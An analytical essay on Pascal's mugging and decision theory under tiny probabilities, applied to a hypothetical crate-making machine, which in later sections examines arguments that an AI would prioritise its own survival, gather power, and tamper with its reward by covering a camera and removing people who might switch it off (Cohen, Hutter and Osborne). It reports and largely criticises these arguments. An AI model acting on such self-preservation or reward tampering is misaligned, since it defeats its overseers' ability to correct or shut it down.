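An imperfect test is worth less. If a test wrongly rejects a safe lubricant 10% of the time and catches an unsafe one 90% of the time, the machine gains an average of 0.882 crates from safe lubricant and loses an average of 0.2 from unsafe lubricant that passes, so the test is worth 0.682 crates. If the test catches an unsafe lubricant only half the time, the average loss rises to 1 crate, which is more than the gain. The machine would then do better to leave the lubricant alone even if it passes, so the test is worth nothing.

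Raising the possible loss from 100 crates to a trillion doesn't raise the value of the perfect test. The machine still does nothing without the test, and it still gains one crate 98% of the time with it. As long as doing nothing is safe, an enormous imagined loss doesn't justify enormous spending on research.

The result is different when the danger exists whatever the machine does. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster in which the machine would lose *L* crates. The disaster could be either of two equally likely kinds, each requiring a different bunker, and the machine can build only one. If it guesses, it still has a 1% chance of losing *L*. Knowing which bunker to build is therefore worth 0.01 × *L*, or 50 million crates if *L* is 5 billion, and this value grows without limit as *L* does. The machine can then end up spending all its steel on research instead of bunkers.

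Good's proof assumes that the agent has a single credence in each possible result, and that looking uses no resources and doesn't affect the danger. The machine can't list the possible results for a threat it has never conceived of, so it has nothing to assign credences to. It can still check how often its past research changed a decision, and how much the change saved. It can also try an unfamiliar process on one isolated press, to limit the loss if something unforeseen goes wrong.

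The same reasoning favours keeping options open. If a machine stores its old press, it can bring it back if the new one proves dangerous. If it keeps some steel in reserve, it can use that steel against a danger it discovers next year. In the discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, one suggestion was to save money and build up other capacities until a good opportunity arises.

A critic in that discussion questioned whether saving is any better, because it gives more power to later decision-makers, who may be just as clueless and do more harm with the extra resources. The objection is weaker for the factory machine, because its future self will probably have the same aim and better records. But the reserve may attract thieves, and the danger may arrive before the machine has learned anything useful. The machine should usually wait when a choice is irreversible and a short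 delay would lose little. If each day of delay means losing a million crates, the machine needs some reason to expect that it will know more by the end of the delay.

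## Can an agent cap its utilities or ignore the smallest probabilities?

If the machine can't learn more before it chooses, it still needs a way to refuse a stranger who threatens 10³⁰ crates. A lower prior lowers the probability of his claim, and an opposite threat is supposed to balance it. Another approach is to cap how much any outcome can matter to the machine, or to have it ignore very small probabilities.

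### How a cap works

A simple example of a bounded utility function is

u(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/*k*)

where *x* is the number of crates, exp(−*x*/*k*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*x*/*k*, and *k* sets the scale. Suppose *k* is 1 billion crates.

| Crates | Utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.632 |
| 3 billion | 0.950 |
| 10 billion | 0.99995 |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | just under 1 |

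Since no prize is worth more than 1, a promise with probability *p* can't be worth more than *p*. Suppose the machine expects to make *w* crates, and a stranger asks for *c* of them in return for an enormous prize. If it refuses, its utility is 1 − exp(−*w*/*k*). If it pays, its expected utility is at most 1 − (1 − *p*) × exp(−(*w* − *c*)/*k*). Comparing the two, the machine should refuse whenever

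*p* ≤ 1 − exp(−*c*/*k*)

When *c* is much smaller than *k*, the right-hand side is almost exactly *c*/*k*. So if the stranger asks for one crate, his promise doesn't justify handing it over at any probability up to about one in a billion, whatever number he names. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gave the mugger's promise a probability of one in 10¹⁶ and valued his wallet at one happy day. If *k* is 10¹⁵ days, no promise would be worth more than a tenth of the wallet.

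Threats work differently, because the machine's utility depends on how much it already has. The cap makes it less interested in further gains but more careful with what it has. With 5 billion crates to come, it has a utility of 0.993 to lose, while the last of those crates adds only about 7 × 10⁻¹². It should therefore give up a crate to remove any danger to the whole factory more probable than about one in 150 billion. When it valued every crate equally, the danger had to be more probable than one in 5 billion.

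The formula also has no lower limit. The factory's output can't fall below zero, but an agent that counted suffering as a negative amount would need a lower limit as well as an upper one, because the formula would give a total of −20 billion a utility of about −485 million.

With both limits in place, every expected utility is finite, so neither the St. Petersburg game nor de Blanc's theorems pose a problem. The agent can also keep all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Applied to gambles with infinitely many possible results, those axioms even favour a cap. Continuity requires that some gamble between the St. Petersburg game and a bad outcome be worse than a modest sure gain. If the game has infinite expected utility, no such gamble exists, because any chance of playing it also has infinite expected utility. The economist Robert Aumann gave a simpler reason in 1977. He found infinite utility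 about as hard to accept as the idea that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of some prize, with death otherwise, could be better than a long, happy and useful life.

### What a cap costs

An agent with capped utilities may turn down vast gains to avoid a slight risk. Suppose the machine expects 10 billion crates, and someone offers to raise this to 10³⁰ with a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing everything. The machine refuses because the offer's expected utility is 0.9999, and it already has 0.99995. If it expected 20 billion crates, it would refuse even at a risk of 1 in 400 million. This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas described, and it gets worse as the agent becomes richer.

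The scale *k* is also arbitrary. With *k* at a million crates, the machine would refuse to give up one crate for any promise less probable than one in a million. With *k* at 10²⁰, it would give up a crate for some promises with a probability of one in 10¹⁹. Its designers can't work out which figure is right from facts about crates. They could choose one that gives sensible answers in familiar cases, but different choices would still give different answers in unfamiliar ones.

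If the cap is high, a mugger can succeed without exceeding it. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal sets *k* at 10¹⁸ happy days. The mugger's offer of 10¹⁸ days then has a utility of 0.632, and at a probability of one in 10¹⁶, its expected utility is about 63 times the utility of the wallet. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a version in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. On heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. On tails, everyone on Earth will suffer for fifty years, and then Satan will make the offer again. Over 20 million tosses, Pascal's chance of winning is only one in a googolplex, but he accepts. Kosonen notes that this can happen even if Pascal's utility is bounded, as long as the upper limit is high enough and the lower limit low enough.

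Her main result about caps is that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, a bounded decision theory will sometimes favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose an agent must choose between giving a billion people one more good year each for certain and tossing a coin that decides whether they all live ten more good years or all die now. Suppose also that each person's interests depend only on their expected number of years. The coin toss gives everyone five years on average, so it is better for every one of them. But if the agent applies the formula to the total, with *k* at a billion years, the toss has an expected utility of 0.50 and the certain year has 0.63, so the agent chooses the certain year even though it is worse for everybody.

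A defender of the cap could deny that value is additive and say that a happy life adds less to the world when many others exist. The value of helping someone would then depend on how many strangers are alive. This particular problem doesn't arise for the factory machine, because crates have no interests.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Under probability discounting, an agent keeps its utilities unchanged but treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714 to solve the puzzle posed by his St. Petersburg game. Later that century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because he thought people of that age ignored the risk. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) revived the idea, which Monton named Nicolausian discounting.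 Monton lets the agent choose the threshold, within reason.

The agent doesn't change its beliefs. It can keep a credence above zero, as Cromwell's rule requires, and evidence can later raise that credence above the threshold. If the factory machine uses Buffon's figure as its threshold, it refuses the mugger however much he promises. It also skips the precaution against a one-in-a-billion danger, because it no longer multiplies that probability by the 5 billion crates at stake.

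Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that an agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both fall below it, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same ignored probability. If two boilers cost the same and explode with probabilities of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20 billion, both below the threshold, the agent has no reason to buy the safer one.

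A fair lottery creates a more basic problem. Suppose it has a billion tickets, and each possible winning number pays a different number of crates, from one to a billion. If the machine holds all the tickets, it is certain to win a prize, but each possible prize has a probability of one in a billion. A simple threshold above that probability excludes every prize, so the machine has no outcomes left to average.

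The same thing can happen with ordinary dangers, because the machine could ignore any danger by dividing it into enough cases. If the chance of a fire this year is 1 in 2,000, the machine should buy sprinklers. But if it divides the fire into a hundred equally likely cases, one for each room where the fire could start, each case has a probability of 1 in 200,000, and the machine ignores them all.

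*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes two improved rules. The first ignores any outcome that is less probable than the most probable one by at least a set factor. It keeps all the lottery prizes because they are equally probable. But suppose the machine has a 50% chance of a quiet year, and the other 50% is spread equally over a million slightly different accidents. With a factor of 10,000, the rule would ignore every accident. The second rule drops the least probable outcomes until their total probability reaches a set amount. It can't drop all the accidents unless that amount is at least one half, but it gives no reason to drop one lottery prize rather than another.

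### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids this. The agent orders the possible results from worst to best, removes a small slice of probability from each end, say 0.01%, and calculates the expected value of the rest. In the billion-ticket lottery, it drops the 100,000 smallest prizes and the 100,000 largest, which leaves the average at about 500 million crates. Counting a fire in each room as a separate case makes no difference if they all cause the same loss, because those cases rank equally.

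The agent can still use the removed slices to break ties. If it does, it will buy the safer of two equally priced boilers, but it won't give up a crate for the extra safety. It also refuses the mugger, because his prize lies in the top 0.01% of results.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for choosing which improbable outcomes to ignore either produces fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the orthodox theory or gives the agent cyclic preferences, such as preferring *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*.

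Tail discounting gives fanatical verdicts when a tiny change in probability affects results in the middle of the range. Suppose the factory has an even chance of surviving the century, and will make 10³⁰ crates if it survives and none if it doesn't. A bunker would raise its chance of survival by one in a billion. Both results are too probable to fall within the tails the machine removes, so it still values the bunker at about 10²¹ crates. But if the risk of destruction were only 1 in 100,000, the machine would ignore the disaster and refuse to give up a single crate for the same improvement.

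Tarsney thinks most practical cases resemble the first one. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and the vote raises it slightly. Someone who works to prevent human extinction slightly changes a probability that is already somewhere between zero and one. To resist tiny probabilities in such cases, an agent would also have to ignore tiny changes in probability, which risks creating cycles.

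### Small risks that add up

An agent that ignores each small risk may accept a large one without noticing. Suppose the factory machine must give up one crate for each daily inspection, and skipping an inspection brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the factory that day. That risk is below Buffon's threshold, so the machine skips the inspection. If it does this every day for 5,000 days, it has about a 4.9% chance of losing the factory. It saves at most 5,000 crates but loses about 120 million in expectation.

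Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), whom Tarsney cites, developed this long-run objection. The obvious reply is to judge the whole policy of skipping inspections instead of each day's choice. The policy's 4.9% risk is well above the threshold, so the machine would then inspect.

But the machine now has to decide which choices to group together. Over two days, skipping inspections carries a risk of only about 1 in 50,000, which it would still ignore. If it expects to keep the factory for only a week, it has little reason to count the other 4,993 days. It might also count inspections at other factories, although it doesn't control them. Different groupings can give different answers, just as different descriptions of the fire did.

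### A money pump against discounting

The devil could run a money pump on an agent with cyclic preferences. An agent without cyclic preferences is still open to a different money pump if it violates independence, the axiom that adding the same extra draw to two options shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Kosonen considers this second pump an especially difficult challenge for people who want to discount small probabilities.

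The factory machine, for example, ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. It prefers option A, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million crates, to option B, 1,000 crates for certain, because it values A at 10,000 crates. Now suppose it must first win a draw, with a 1% chance of success, to get either option. A then gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million crates, which it ignores. B gives it a 1% chance of 1,000 crates, which it values at 10 crates. The machine now prefers B, so adding the same draw to both options has reversed its preference.

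Suppose the machine starts with ticket A and judges every trade by itself.

| Step | What the machine has afterwards | What it thinks this is worth | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ticket A | 0 crates | 0 crates |
| It pays one crate to swap A for B | Ticket B | 10 crates | 1 crate |
| The first draw succeeds | 1,000 crates | 1,000 crates | 1 crate |
| It pays one crate to swap these for the long shot | A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million crates | 10,000 crates | 2 crates |

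The machine now has what ticket A would have given it after a successful draw, minus the two crates it gave up. If the first draw had failed, both tickets would have been worthless and the machine would have given up one crate. Either way, it ends up worse off than if it had kept ticket A.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the term "myopic choice" for judging each choice in isolation. A machine that looked ahead would predict that it would swap back, and would refuse the first trade. This is a fair defence, since Gustafsson thinks a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance.

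But we can change the trades so that the machine loses a crate because it looks ahead. Suppose it starts with ticket B and knows that if the first draw succeeds, someone will offer it the long shot in exchange for the 1,000 crates, and it will accept. From its present point of view, keeping ticket B therefore means ending up with a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million crates, which it considers worthless. If someone offers to cancel the later trade for one crate, the machine agrees, because a secure 1% chance of 1,000 crates is worth 10 crates to it. It could have had that same chance without giving up a crate by refusing the later trade.

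Kosonen's thesis considers resolute choice as one way out. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. The machine could plan to keep ticket B and refuse the long shot, so it wouldn't need to pay anyone to cancel the later offer. But if the draw succeeds, the machine has to refuse something it values at 10,000 crates to keep 1,000, just because it preferred this plan before the draw. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice, but it may be easier for a machine than for a person, since the machine's designers can build in a commitment.

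She also lists self-regulation, where an agent avoids choices that would let someone exploit it. The machine would refuse to pay the crate because it can see that it would end up with ticket B minus a crate, when it could have ticket B without paying. If it then accepted the long shot after a successful draw, it would avoid a sure loss, but it would have followed a course that it considered worthless at the start. So an agent that discounts small probabilities can escape the money pump, but only if it stops choosing simply by the value it assigns to each option at the time.

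An agent that maximises the expected value of a capped utility function satisfies independence, so it doesn't have this problem. This is a considerable advantage over discounting small probabilities, even though the scale of the cap is also arbitrary.

### Letting background uncertainty decide

Some of the trouble comes from requiring a theory to rank every pair of options. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a weaker theory based on stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. On his theory, an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

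At first this seems far too permissive. If only lives matter, we would expect a good theory to rank a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives above a 0.51 chance of saving 10. But the second option has a better chance of saving at least one life, so the first doesn't dominate it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also allow either choice.

Tarsney's theory becomes much stricter when the agent is also unsure how much value the world contains apart from its choice. He calls this background uncertainty. Suppose a gamble saves two lives if a coin lands heads and ends one if it lands tails. Considered alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. Now suppose the agent cares about the total number of lives in the world, which it knows only roughly.

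Pick any total, *x*. The gamble makes the difference between missing *x* and reaching it if the background total falls short by at most two and the coin lands heads. It makes the opposite difference if the background total reaches *x* with less than one life to spare and the coin lands tails. So the gamble improves the chance of reaching *x* whenever

½ × P > ½ × P

The first interval is twice as wide as the second. If the probability curve never falls by more than half over a distance of three lives, the first interval always contains more probability, and the gamble dominates doing nothing.

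Tarsney illustrates this with the Cauchy distribution, a fat-tailed curve that here has half its probability within 10 lives of the middle. For a total 8 lives below the middle, the gamble gains about 1.8 percentage points of probability and loses about 1.0. The gains also exceed the losses at every other total. A curve with very thin tails could fail the test, because far enough from the middle it falls by more than half over three lives.

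He proves more generally that if the tails fall off no faster than an exponential curve, and the background uncertainty is wide enough, any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant. The agent then has to choose it, even though expected value is not part of the theory.

We can apply the test to the factory's original precaution, where the machine can give up one crate to remove a danger to its 5 billion crates. Suppose the machine also cares about crates from other factories, and its uncertainty about their total output follows a Cauchy distribution. The table shows how probable the danger must be before taking the precaution dominates not taking it.

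| Half the probability for other factories' output lies within | The machine must take the precaution if the danger is more probable than about |
|---|---|
| 10 million crates of the middle | 1 in 14 million |
| 1 billion crates of the middle | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 1 trillion crates of the middle | 1 in 5 billion |

Ordinary expected value gives one in 5 billion in every row. With a trillion crates of background uncertainty, Tarsney's theory gives practically the same answer. With only 10 million crates, the machine may either ignore the one-in-a-billion danger or take the precaution.

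Unlike expected value, the test limits how much a larger possible loss can affect the decision. In the first row, the machine may ignore a danger less probable than about 1 in 14 million even if the stakes rise from 5 billion crates to 3↑↑↑↑3. Giving up a crate definitely lowers the machine's chance of reaching totals near the middle, and a very improbable rescue can't make up for that, however many crates it rescues. Tarsney proves a general condition of this kind and concludes that agents may decline gambles like Pascal's mugging.

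This is a better reason for a threshold than the fact that Frenchmen of a certain age ignored their risk of death. But the threshold depends on how uncertain the agent is, and Wilkinson used the same effect to argue for fanaticism. It is also strange that the machine's duty to protect its own factory should depend on how uncertain it is about factories it can't affect.

In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) thinks it absurd to replace expected value completely with stochastic dominance, because it doesn't rank two options when neither dominates the other. He prefers to use stochastic dominance as a backup when expected values fail, as they do in Russell's comparison of two St. Petersburg games.

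### The argument against anti-fanaticism

Someone who dislikes fanaticism might want a theory that *requires* the agent to refuse tiny changes in probability. Tarsney argues that no such theory can be fully satisfactory. He means any theory on which, for some improvement and some small probability, the agent must prefer getting the improvement for certain to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

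His argument assumes that any outcome can be made better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences never run in a cycle. To keep the table small, suppose the machine would always rather have one extra crate than move one quarter of the probability to a better result. A draw has four equally likely results, and the table shows how many crates each option gives.

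| Option | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At each step, the machine gains one crate in three of the four results and loses four crates in the other. This is equivalent to gaining one crate for certain but giving up a one-quarter chance of a much better result. The machine must therefore prefer P1 to P0, P2 to P1, P3 to P2 and P4 to P3. But it must also prefer P0 to P4, because P0 gives it five crates for certain and P4 gives it only four.

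A threshold of one quarter is unrealistically high, but the argument works for any threshold. At 1 in 10,000, the series has 10,000 steps and takes the machine from 10,001 crates for certain to 10,000. Tarsney agrees that such a long cycle would be difficult to exploit, but he still thinks cyclic preferences are a lot to accept in order to avoid fanaticism.

An agent with capped utility avoids the cycle, so it must sometimes prefer a tiny change in probability to a sure improvement. Suppose *k* is 1 billion crates and the machine will almost certainly make 20 billion. A billion extra crates would add only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ to its utility. Reducing the risk of total loss by two in a billion would add about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the machine would choose the reduction, even though it raises the expected number of crates by only 40.

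The cap could stop this only if utility became completely flat above some level, so that the machine treated, for example, every total above 20 billion crates as equally good. Tarsney finds a flat limit implausible because the agent would have no reason to prefer the better of two outcomes above that level. He also describes a form of discounting that ignores any gain, however large, if it affects too small a range of the ordered results. This discounting completely satisfies the anti-fanatic, but it produces the cycle.

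Tarsney suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should accept incomplete preferences instead. The machine could start by preferring P0 to P4 and having no other preferences among the options in the table. If it moved from P0 to P1, it would record that it now ranked P1 at least as high as P0, and it would do the same when it moved to P2 and then P3. If someone then offered P4, it would refuse, because its recorded rankings and its original preference together imply that it ranks P3 above P4.

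Such a machine can turn down long shots for a long time without incurring a sure loss. Incomplete preferences also permit it to refuse the mugger but don't require it to, so its designers would still have to decide which it does.

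## Would an artificial agent spend everything on defence against unknown threats?

A machine's designers could cap its utilities or have it ignore small probabilities. Some people think such choices would make little difference, because any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that its safety has to come first. *Alignment is not intelligent*, a LessWrong post by "DL" built around a dialogue with the chatbot Claude, defends this view. It claims that a machine built to make paper clips would put all its effort into surviving, as a means to making them. It also makes the separate claim that an intelligent machine would not keep paper clips as its goal, in case something else turns out to matter more.

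### Why survival might come first

The argument for the first claim is that a destroyed machine makes no clips, so all its plans depend on its survival. Comets, aliens or something nobody has foreseen might destroy it, and it can never confirm that it has dealt with every such threat. Any energy it uses to make clips could have gone to safety. DL asks why it would be rational for the machine to put less than 100% of its effort into safety, and concludes that it would put off making clips, probably forever.

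Many people who study advanced AI accept part of this. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro developed in 2008, machines with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means to them, including their own survival. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) compares this to predicting that a stranger values health and wealth, which help with almost anything a person might want. Kristijonas Cyras, who criticised the argument in *AGI is impossible to control*, said its conclusion was close to this thesis and to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't bring you coffee if it's dead.

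A robot told to fetch coffee fails if it is destroyed, but it also fails if it spends all its time protecting itself. A machine whose only goal is to make crates should value its survival only for the crates it makes possible. If a newer machine could run the factory and make twice as many, the old one should let its owners scrap it.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines a paperclip maximizer's utility as the number of clips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. The LessWrong commenter gerardus mercator used much the same measure to compare two strategies. In the first, the machine puts all its effort into preserving itself and never makes a clip, so its expected utility is zero. In the second, it makes one clip as quickly as it can, then puts all its effort into preserving itself. If it has a chance *p* of finishing the clip, and the clip lasts *s* seconds on average,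 its expected utility is *p* × *s*, which is more than zero. The second strategy is therefore better, even though it makes the machine slightly less likely to survive.

This refutes the claim that the machine should never make clips. It doesn't show that the machine will make many, because the better of these two strategies still puts practically everything into defence. We also need to know what share of its resources should go to defence and how long the machine should wait before starting production. The two models below are illustrations, not published results, and their formulas for how well defence works are invented.

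### How large a share should go to defence?

The hazard is the chance per unit of time that something destroys the factory, given that it has survived so far. Suppose the factory has no fixed lifetime and runs until something destroys it. The machine gives a constant share *x* of its resources to defence and the rest to production, and the hazard is

*h* × exp(−*kx*)

where *h* is the hazard without any defence and *k* measures how well defence works. With a constant hazard, the factory lasts for 1 divided by the hazard on average. It makes crates at 1 − *x* of its full rate, so its expected output, measured in days of full production, is

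(1 − *x*) × exp(*kx*) / *h*

A larger *x* makes the factory last longer but slows production. If *k* is greater than 1, output is highest at *x* = 1 − 1/*k*. Suppose *k* is 5, so each 20% of the machine's resources spent on defence divides the hazard by about 2.7. Suppose also that *h* is 1 in 5,000 per day and full production is still a million crates a day.

| Share spent on defence | Average life of the factory | Expected output |
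|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 days | 5 billion crates |
| 50% | 61,000 days | 30 billion crates |
| 80% | 273,000 days | 55 billion crates |
| 90% | 450,000 days | 45 billion crates |
| 99% | 706,000 days | 7 billion crates |
| 100% | 742,000 days | 0 crates |

The best share to spend on defence is 80%, which gives about eleven times as many crates as no defence. Spending everything on defence would keep the factory going for about 2,000 years, but it would make no crates.

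So DL is right that a sensible machine might spend most of its resources on defence. If *k* were 100, the best share would be 99%. But no value of *k* makes the best share 100%, and if *k* is 1 or less, the machine should spend nothing on defence.

The best share doesn't depend on *h*. If there are twice as many threats as the machine believed, its expected output halves whatever share it chooses, so 80% is still best. Learning that more threats exist is therefore no reason to spend a larger share on defence, unless defence also works better against them.

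Defence probably works worse against unknown threats than sprinklers do against fire. Suppose we add a second hazard that no defence can reduce. If it is a tenth as large as *h*, the best share for defence falls from 80% to about 52%. If it is as large as *h*, the best share is about 21%, and if it is four times as large or more, the best share is zero. The more likely the machine is to be destroyed by something it can't guard against, the more it should favour making crates while it still can over defence.

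### When should production start?

In that model, the machine has to keep spending on defence to stay safe. But a wall or a discovery can go on protecting the factory after the machine has finished working on it. Suppose the machine spends its first *t* years entirely on defence and then switches entirely to production. The hazard after *t* years of defence is

*h* / (1 + *t*)

and it stays at that level once production starts. The machine's chance of surviving until then is (1 + *t*)^(−*h*), and the factory then lasts (1 + *t*)/*h* years on average. Multiplying the two gives an expected output, in years of production, of

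(1 + *t*)^(1 − *h*) / *h*

If *h* is below 1, this grows without limit as *t* increases. The table shows what happens when *h* is 0.5.

| Years of defence first | Chance of surviving until production | Average years of production after that | Expected years of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 99 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 9,999 | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |

For any starting date the machine considers, a later one is better, so no date is best. Similarly, there was no best time to press the button in Wyeth and Hutter's example, because the reward kept rising as the agent waited. But if the machine keeps postponing production for this reason, it never makes a crate, which is the worst possible result. DL's prediction could come true here even though the machine cares only about crates.

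However, the problem disappears if some danger remains whatever the machine does. With an extra hazard of 1% a year, the machine should start production after about 20 years, and with 0.1%, after about 206. Discounting future crates at 1% a year has exactly the same effect as an extra 1% hazard. A cap on utility can also help. Under the bounded utility formula used earlier, with *k* set at 100 years of output, the machine should start after 49 years.

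In the model, the machine also can't defend itself and make crates at the same time. If it could split its effort equally from the first day, its defences would build up at half speed, but its expected output would be infinite. That is better than any starting date in the table, although nearly all of the total comes from very improbable long lifetimes. Giving defence a 60% share also makes expected output infinite, so the machine can't use expected value to choose between the two splits. With either split, though, it makes crates from the beginning.

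The machine's *estimate* of the hazard may also fall in roughly this way. Under Laplace's rule, it falls in proportion to 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe days. This is no reason to delay making crates, because safe days accumulate while the machine makes them.

*AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* appeals to infinite stakes instead, but then the expected utilities of defence and production would be either both infinite or both undefined. One commenter on the post objected that being unable to disprove "an outcome with infinite utility exists" doesn't give it a probability, since the phrase may be meaningless. Another pointed out that seeking power to reach undiscovered outcomes makes sense only under certain priors. A machine that expected most of those outcomes to be terrible would have less reason to look for them.

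### Doubt about a finished job

Both models assume that the machine always wants more crates, so spending resources on defence leaves fewer for production. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with a modest goal might not be easier to satisfy.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make at least a million paper clips. Once it has made them, its only evidence of success comes from its senses, which could be wrong. If it follows Cromwell's rule, it never assigns zero probability to having miscounted, and making more clips reduces the chance that it is short. If the goal is *exactly* a million, the machine can keep counting and inspecting the clips, and build more computers to check its reasoning. Allowing a margin, such as anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000, doesn't remove the doubt.

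Suppose the factory machine's only goal is to make a million crates, and it makes them in a day. It assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to having miscounted, and it could reduce this to one in a trillion by using all its remaining steel to build better counting equipment. The gain is tiny, but the machine has no other use for the steel. A limited goal can therefore bring a machine closer to spending everything on safety than an unlimited goal does, because once the job seems finished, the machine no longer needs its resources for production.

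This argument assumes that the machine maximises its probability of success, can always reduce its doubt by checking more, and places no value on unused resources. If it valued unused steel even slightly, it would eventually stop checking. Suppose its doubt starts at 1 in 1,000, and each thousand crates' worth of steel it uses for checking divides that doubt by about 2.7. If leaving one crate's worth unused is worth a billionth as much as achieving the goal, the machine should stop after using about 6,900 crates' worth, when its doubt has fallen to one in a million.

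Bostrom also considered telling the machine to stop at a 95% probability of success. He warned that this doesn't exclude extravagant plans. A plan that turns the whole region into counting equipment also meets that threshold, and the instruction doesn't favour a more modest one.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to a learning agent as its reward. The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched, so the agent can't tell which of them determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the agent has a reason to keep that 1 in front of the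 camera.

The agent can't get a reward above 1, but somebody might take away the paper or switch the agent off. The agent can always use more energy to make either less likely. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably remove possible threats and use all the energy it could get to secure its reward.

The argument depends on the agent planning rationally over a long future and forming hypotheses at least as well as people do. The agent must also have no strong bias towards the goal its designers intended, and be able to test alternatives to that goal without losing much reward. Finally, it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Capping the agent's utility doesn't answer the argument, because the rewards already have an upper limit.

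### Could an unknown goal bind every rational agent?

DL's second claim opposes the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012 and which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. DL replies that an agent can't rule out that its final goal will change, or that there is an objectively correct goal it hasn't discovered. DL concludes that since power is useful for most goals, an intelligent agent should gather power to prepare for all of them. It compares this to accepting free checked baggage on a flight when you don't expect to need it.

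This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. DL argues that if there is no objective goal, nothing matters and the agent loses nothing by preparing for one, while if there is one, preparing improves the agent's chance of achieving it. But the factory machine already has a goal, so every crate it gives up to prepare is a loss by its own standard, even if no objective goal exists. If one does exist, the machine has no reason to pursue it unless its program already makes it care about such goals. The traveller, by contrast, has a reason to take the free baggage because they already want a comfortable trip.

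A designer could build a machine to pursue whatever goal turns out to be correct. That machine would have a reason to investigate what that goal is, but only because its designer gave it that reason. It also couldn't assume that gathering power was a safe way to prepare, since the correct goal might be to use as few resources as possible.

In the discussion of *Alignment is not intelligent*, a commenter asked DL to imagine a kind person with a 1% chance of inheriting a disorder that would turn him into a violent psychopath. He would avoid learning his friends' weaknesses, rather than noting them in case he later wanted to torture his friends, and would warn them to be suspicious if he ever changed. By contrast, someone who hates chocolate but knows he will love it tomorrow might buy some today, because his underlying goal of enjoying himself stays the same.

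DL responded by describing a machine that makes cups but knows that from New Year it will want paper clips instead. Its only option is to start a paper-clip factory, which takes six hours to produce anything. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* uses a similar case and argues that the machine should start the factory now, because intelligence means steering the future towards desired outcomes and the machine knows that paper clips will be the desired outcome after New Year.

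But until midnight the machine's only goal is to make cups. The commenter answered that if the machine's program compares actions by the number of cups they lead to, every starting time is equally good, and the machine might as well pick one at random. If starting the factory used up the material for even one cup, the machine should not start it. DL also reported that two chatbots would start the factory at 6 p.m. on New Year's Eve and a third at midnight. These answers don't show what a program that ranks actions only by cups would do.

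### Rewriting a goal to resist muggers

A machine normally has a reason to keep its goal. Miller and colleagues explain that a paper-clip maker considering a switch to thumbtacks will choose whichever goal leads to more paper clips, which will usually be its present one. They think a machine might still change its goal if it expects the change to be an improvement *by its old utility function*, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its new utility function.

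Pascal's mugging could meet these conditions. Miller and colleagues think the machine might pay even if its credence in a threat to eradicate paper clips on a cosmic scale were only around 10⁻¹². The machine could protect itself by changing its utility function so that paying would no longer maximise utility. Swindlers who could see the change would probably leave it alone.

However, the machine has to evaluate this change with its old utility function, which still counts every threatened clip in full. Whether it approves the change depends on a guess about how a real wizard would behave, as did the earlier choice between always paying and always refusing. And if the machine's expected utilities are undefined, as in de Blanc's theorem, it can't make the comparison. Designers therefore can't assume that a machine vulnerable to muggers will fix itself.

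The remedy also works only against threats that other agents choose to make. Ignoring a natural danger, such as a comet, would not make it less likely to strike and would leave the machine less protected, so the machine has no reason to rewrite its goal to ignore such dangers.

Defining what the machine should refuse is also hard. Miller and colleagues suggest making it strongly averse to giving in to blackmail, but they ask how giving in differs from paying a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee for free. An agent splitting $100 with another could program itself to reject any split that gives it less than $80. This works well against a flexible opponent, but if both agents do it, neither gets anything.

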